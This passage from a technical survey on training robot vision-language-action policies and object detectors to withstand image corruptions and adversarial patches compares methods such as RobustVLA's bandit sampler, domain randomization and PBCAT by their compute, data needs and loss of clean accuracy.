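*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a simple form of adversarial selection to the VLA $\pi_0$. At each training step, the program picks one type of corruption from a list that includes camera noise, image rotation and reworded instructions, rather than searching for the worst lamp or camera position.

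The choice is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. The program has to use the corruptions known to be harmful but also keep trying the others, because the model changes during training. At step $n$ it chooses the type $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}} ,$$

where $r_i$ measures how much that corruption has recently raised the loss and $n_i$ counts how often the program has chosen it. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$. A corruption chosen 10 times gets a bonus of 0.83, while one chosen 500 times gets 0.12, so the program returns to neglected types now and then. As in the 2018 work on learned samplers, the printed signs disagree: the equation rewards an increase in the loss, but the pseudocode updates the bandit with minus the loss.

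The full method also includes adversarial training in the narrower sense, adding small optimized changes to the image pixels (up to 8 on a 0–255 scale) and to the actions in the training data. The fairest test of the bandit is therefore to remove it and keep these additions. The table gives success rates on LIBERO for corruptions of the camera image, and the average over all 17 corruption types, which also include changed instructions and disturbed movements.

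| Change | $\pi_0$ | Random choice of corruption | Full method without bandit | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 94.4 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
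| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 94.2 |
| Lighting | 94.3 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 95.6 |
| Average of all 17 types | 62.6 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

Random choice raised the average on the eight visual changes in the table from 70.4% to 73.7%, but the overall average fell because the model became worse at handling altered instructions. With misleading or irrelevant text, success dropped from 79.2% to 56.7%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to a few easy corruptions.

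The bandit added 7.3 points to the overall average and 11.6 points to the average over the eight visual changes. Its exact contribution is uncertain because the version without it did worse than random choice on rotated and shifted images. That version may have concentrated on the wrong corruptions, or the optimized noise may have interfered with learning to handle those images. Still, the full method produced a clear gain and reduced clean performance by only half a point.

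The method helped OpenVLA less evenly. Average success over the 17 types rose from 34.4% to 47.6%, but success under changed lighting barely rose, from 64.4% to 64.9%. On one task with a real arm, ordinary $\pi_0$ trained on 25 demonstrations succeeded in 37.5% of attempts under disturbances, compared with 92.5% for the full method. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 65.0% and 95.0%. Because these comparisons test the whole method at once, they don't show how much of the gain came from the bandit.

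The test used mostly the same kinds of corruption as training and did not include an optimized patch. The optimized pixel noise in training was a faint change to the whole picture, and training on such noise does not necessarily protect against patches.

### Parameters outside the search

All these methods search only the parameters that someone included. In a 2016 test, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass of their hopping robot fixed during training and varied the robot's other properties. The policy worked over a fairly wide range of masses, but not as well as one trained with varying mass.

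An attacker can target whatever the adversarial search left out during training. In 2024, Shi and colleagues trained a walking robot against an adversary that could push it forwards, backwards and to one side, but not to the other. A new adversary that could push it to either side made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction missing from training.

For the same reason, a sampler that controls lamps, camera angles and object positions does not directly protect against an optimized patch. The car-detection sampler of 2018 could place a car at the edge of the picture, but its simulator took textures from a bank of 100, so the sampler could not have produced a pattern outside that bank however long it trained.

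Adding the patch's pixels to the scene parameters would remove this restriction but make the search much harder. The CLEVR sampler stored a separate probability for each of its 252 combinations, but a 50 by 50 colour patch has $2^{7500}$ possible patterns even if each of its 7,500 values can only be high or low. REINFORCE could instead adjust a probability for each value, but it would have to estimate the effect of every value from a single loss per scene. The gradient used in adversarial training gives the direction in which to change every value at once.

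A training program could combine the two methods by using a learned sampler to choose the lamp, the camera angle and the patch's position, and gradient steps to choose its colours. Rao and colleagues did something similar for image classifiers in 2020, searching for the patch's position by trial and for its colours by gradient. For a flat card in a simulated scene, the program can calculate which image pixels each part of the card covers, so it can pass the gradient back to the card's colours. None of the experiments in this section tried this combination.

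## What each approach costs in data and compute

Training a robot against random scenes and optimized patches at once would require people to record demonstrations, a simulator to render scenes or run the robot in them, and processors to run images through the network and compute gradients. A method can need little of one and a lot of another, so they are covered separately below.

### Demonstrations, scenes and passes

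A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per update, listed as one pair in the table.

| Method | Extra demonstrations | Rendering or simulation | Passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 1 pair |
| Random changes to recorded images | None | None | 1 pair |
| Domain randomization in a simulator | None, if the simulator supplies labels or can replay actions | Every varied scene | 1 pair |
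| Learned scene sampler (Khirodkar and colleagues, 2018) | None | Two batches of scenes per update | 1 pair and 1 forward pass |
| Adversarial training with $K$ inner steps | None | None | $K+1$ pairs |
| The same with a full search for the patch's position | None | None | $K+1$ pairs and $4K$ forward passes |

Randomly changing recorded images adds almost no compute. Watanabe and colleagues needed about 114 hours to train SmolVLA on one graphics processor (GPU), whether or not they varied the colours.

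In domain randomization, most of the data and compute goes into generating scenes. When Akkaya and colleagues trained their camera network in 2019, they rendered the images on separate machines, each with one GPU and eight processor cores, and used enough machines that training never had to wait for images.

Wider variation can also require more training updates. In the same 2019 work, policies for turning a block in a robot hand took longer to train from scratch when the fixed randomization ranges were wider. Training was much faster when the ranges started narrow and widened automatically.

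Domain randomization also reduces accuracy in simulation by some amount. The 2019 camera network misjudged the orientation of a Rubik's cube by 6.5 degrees on simulated images, compared with 4.0 degrees for a network trained without randomization. But on real images, its error was 7.8 degrees, compared with 128.8 degrees for the other network.

### What the inner maximization adds

Each inner step needs a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and updating the network needs one more of each. The full position search that Rao and colleagues used in 2020 adds four forward passes per inner step, one for each direction the patch can move.

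The next table shows this calculation for 100,000 updates. The last column uses the common rule of thumb that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a forward pass alone counts as a third of a forward-backward pair.

| Inner steps $K$ | Pairs without position search | Extra forward passes for the search | Total with the search, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
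| 1 | 200,000 | 400,000 | about 333,000 |
| 10 | 1,100,000 | 4,000,000 | about 2,433,000 |

If ordinary training takes one day, training with ten inner steps takes 11 days, and the position search extends this to about 24.

The actual factor depends on the implementation. An inner step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the network's parameters, and skipping the parameter gradients can save about a third of the step's computation. Attacking only some of the images also reduces computation. In 2020, Rao and colleagues optimized patches for half of each batch, using 25 steps. By the same count, an update took about 13.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one with random patch positions, and about 30 times as much with the full search over positions.

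For a robot policy, the factor may be higher than $K+1$. Watanabe and colleagues keep SmolVLA's vision encoder fixed, so ordinary training doesn't compute gradients through it. An attack on the pixels needs those gradients, so an inner step could take more compute than an ordinary update. With ten inner steps, 114 hours would become at least roughly 1,250 hours, or 52 days.

For object detectors, the compute can also grow with the number of objects, because every object in an image can carry a patch. *PBCAT* estimates that the search of Rao and colleagues needs $n \times k \times (1+t)$ pairs per update for $n$ objects, $k$ inner steps and $t$ candidate positions. With five people in the image, ten steps and four positions, this is 250 pairs. The rectangle training of Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) searches for a position only once, so it needs $n \times (t+k)$ pairs, although $t$ is much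 larger when the rectangle slides across the whole image. The PBCAT method needs one pair regardless of the number of objects.

This analysis probably overstates how much compute the older methods need. It counts a forward and a backward pass for each position tried, when a forward pass is enough. It also multiplies the gradient steps by the number of objects, although a single backward pass can supply the gradients for every patch in the image, as it does in PBCAT. Li and colleagues did not run the older methods on detectors, so they have no measured times to compare with these estimates.

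### Published budgets

| Network | Training | Reported budget |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network for a block in a robot hand (2019) | Domain randomization with automatically widened ranges | 12.8 hours on a pool of machines with eight GPUs each, plus rendering |
| Policy for turning the block (2019) | Domain randomization with automatically widened ranges | 13.8 days at a quarter of the team's usual scale |
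| SmolVLA, simulated tasks (2026) | With or without random colours | 114 hours on one RTX A5000 for 200,000 updates |
| SmolVLA, real arm (2026) | With or without random colours | About 48 hours on one RTX A5000 for 100,000 updates |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm (2026) | With or without random colours | About 42 hours on one RTX Pro 6000 for 100,000 updates |
| OpenVLA's visual encoder (2025) | Adversarial training with patches, $K=1$ | At most 50,000 updates with 16 images each |
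| Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR (2025) | PBCAT | 44, 38 and 48 hours on eight RTX 3090s |

Readers can't use the table to rank these methods by data or compute, because the networks, tasks, GPUs and batch sizes all differ. An hour on a pool of machines in 2019 involves a different amount of computation from an hour on one GPU in 2026, and an update of a visual encoder isn't equivalent to an update of a whole VLA. The best policies of 2019 also trained for several months, far longer than the runs in the table.

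Costs can be compared fairly only within a single study. In a 2019 study, training the camera network took 12.8 hours with automatically chosen randomization ranges and 13.6 hours with ranges chosen by hand, and the automatic ranges gave slightly smaller errors on real images. The study also trained two block-turning policies for almost 14 days each, changing only how the ranges were set. In ten attempts per policy on the real hand, the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successful turns in a row, compared with 2.7 for the other.

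In tests by Li and colleagues, PBCAT took 29% to 50% longer than adversarial training on whole-image changes, which took 34, 26 and 32 hours for the same three detectors. They attribute the extra time to selecting patch locations on the CPU and expect a GPU version to be faster. They also describe PBCAT's training time as comparable to that of standard training, but the published hours cover only the two kinds of adversarial training. Those hours also exclude the adversarial training of the image network that each detector starts from, which Li and colleagues took from earlier work.

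Because Xu and colleagues trained only the encoder, the large backbone doesn't have to run during training. The loss uses images and instructions but no recorded actions, so someone could extend the training set without more demonstrations. However, $K+1$ underestimates the computation per update. The original encoder processes the unaltered image, the new encoder processes both the unaltered and the patched image, and improving the patch takes at least one more forward-backward pair. The total is more than three pairs instead of two. The paper gives no training hours. It states the 50,000 updates and the batch size for making patches, but they probably apply to the defence as well, because the defence algorithm uses the same symbol for the number of updates.

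Demonstrations still have to be collected separately. Watanabe and colleagues recorded 50 on their real arm for the one-ball task and 240 for the two-ball task, and randomizing the colours did not require any more.

Watanabe and colleagues' search for a harmful lamp took 4 to 14 hours, depending on the task suite. An adaptive test would have repeated that search for a defended model, adding at most about 12% to the 114 hours of training.

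Using the same search as an inner maximization would be impractical, since 200,000 searches of four hours each would take 91 years. A rougher search over the colour settings is feasible. A program could try three random settings for each image and train on the one with the highest loss. The three extra forward passes would make training take two to four times as much compute, depending on how much of the usual compute goes to the backward pass. Watanabe and colleagues did not test this rougher search.

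### Cheaper inner loops

PBCAT repeats each batch eight times and uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the network, so it needs no separate inner steps. Li and colleagues took this technique from free adversarial training, a 2019 method. With it, 100,000 updates take 100,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, the same as ordinary training, but the network sees only 12,500 different batches. Each perturbation is also slightly out of date, because the program computed it before the latest network update. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) mention this problem in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, but note that reusing gradients from the previous step still improves robustness in practice.

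If each PBCAT update used ten separate inner steps instead, training Faster R-CNN could take as long as 484 hours (almost three weeks) on the same eight GPUs, rather than 44 hours.

Another option is to take a single inner step, which needs two pairs of forward and backward passes per update. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR10 in 2017 need eight pairs, so a single step cuts the computation by three quarters. However, one-step training can suddenly produce the false robustness that Mądry and colleagues saw. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network becomes more robust to both one-step and multi-step attacks for many updates, but then its accuracy under multi-step attacks can fall almost to zero within a short stretch of training.

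The one-step search can miss harmful perturbations because it tests only one point in the allowed set. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1 both without a perturbation and after the full step, but 5 halfway along. The training loss doesn't reveal this error, but an attacker who takes smaller steps finds it at once.

Testing with a multi-step attack during training can detect a collapse in robustness. Suppose the program pauses every 1,000 updates to run a 20-step attack on ten batches of held-out images. The test takes about 200 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 2,000 for the training between tests, so it adds about 10% to the compute. If robustness has collapsed, the engineer can go back to the last good version of the network.

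### How many examples robustness needs

Extra passes may not be enough if the training set is too small. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied simple models of data in which they could prove how many examples a learner needs. In one of them, an image $x$ with $d$ values belongs to one of two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, and has the form

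$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z .$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the typical image of class $+1$, with length $\sqrt{d}$, and $z$ is Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as high as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) restate the 2018 result that one labelled example is then enough for high accuracy on unaltered images, but the number needed for robustness to small changes in every value grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

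To see where the difference comes from, let $d = 10{,}000$, let every value of $\theta^*$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\sigma = 5$. The learner multiplies each of $n$ examples by its label and averages the results to get weights $w$, then classifies a new image by the sign of $w \cdot x$. An attacker who can change each value in the image by 0.8 lowers the score for the right class by $0.8\sum_i |w_i|$, the same kind of sum as in the patch example.

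| Examples $n$ | Noise in each weight | Average score | Reduction by the attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10,000 | 32,600 | −22,600 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10,000 | 12,000 | −2,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 8,100 | 1,900 |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. On an unaltered image, the noise largely cancels across 10,000 values, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. The attacker can exploit the noise in every weight at once, so none of it cancels. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes around $\sigma^2$ examples to reduce it to about the size of the signal, which is 1. If $\sigma$ grows with $d^{1/4}$, the number of examples needed grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

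The result depends strongly on the data. In a second model from 2018, Schmidt and colleagues let each value be only $+1$ or $-1$, roughly like the black and white pixels of a handwritten digit. Linear classifiers again needed many examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any small change, so it doesn't need the large number of extra examples. Adding this step also reduced the number of MNIST digits that a neural network needed to become robust. Rounding would not help against a patch, which can change pixels from black to white.

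Later theory connects the amount of data to the size of the network. Lechner and colleagues (2022) describe a 2021 result that a network needs at least about $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ examples of $d$ values each smoothly, whereas $n$ parameters are enough if the fit need not be smooth. Their own gesture-recognition data set had about 1,830 training images with 196,608 colour values each, so a smooth fit would need about 360 million parameters. The standard networks they tested on it ranged from 22 million to 304 million. The estimate is rough, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that an image has far fewer than $d$ independent values, but it suggests that more data alone will not make a small network robust.

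None of these theorems specifies how many demonstrations a VLA needs, but they suggest that small robot data sets are a poor starting point for adversarial training. A simulator could supply more labelled scenes, which would reduce the need to collect data but require compute for rendering.

### Lost clean performance

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) found that adversarial training on whole-image changes made a real robot less reliable. A camera network recognized gestures that switched a mobile robot on and off. Over seven test scenarios, the robot acted on 2 misread gestures after ordinary training, 2 after training on pixel changes of up to 1 out of 255, and 18 after training on changes of up to 2. Accuracy on clean images was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9% respectively. The network had little chance to adapt, because only its last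 few layers were retrained, on 1,825 images. A 2022 study by Lechner and colleagues covered 456 models, including larger networks and better training methods, but tested driving in a simulator. Ordinary training still gave the best driving. On gestures, the largest network reached 88.9% on new clean images after a stronger form of adversarial training, compared with 85.9% after ordinary training, although the best ordinary network of any size reached 94.1%. Training on patches has usually caused smaller accuracy losses, of 0.8 points for PBCAT and about 1.5 for Xu and colleagues' defence, although rectangle training reduced accuracy on traffic signs by about six points in 2019.
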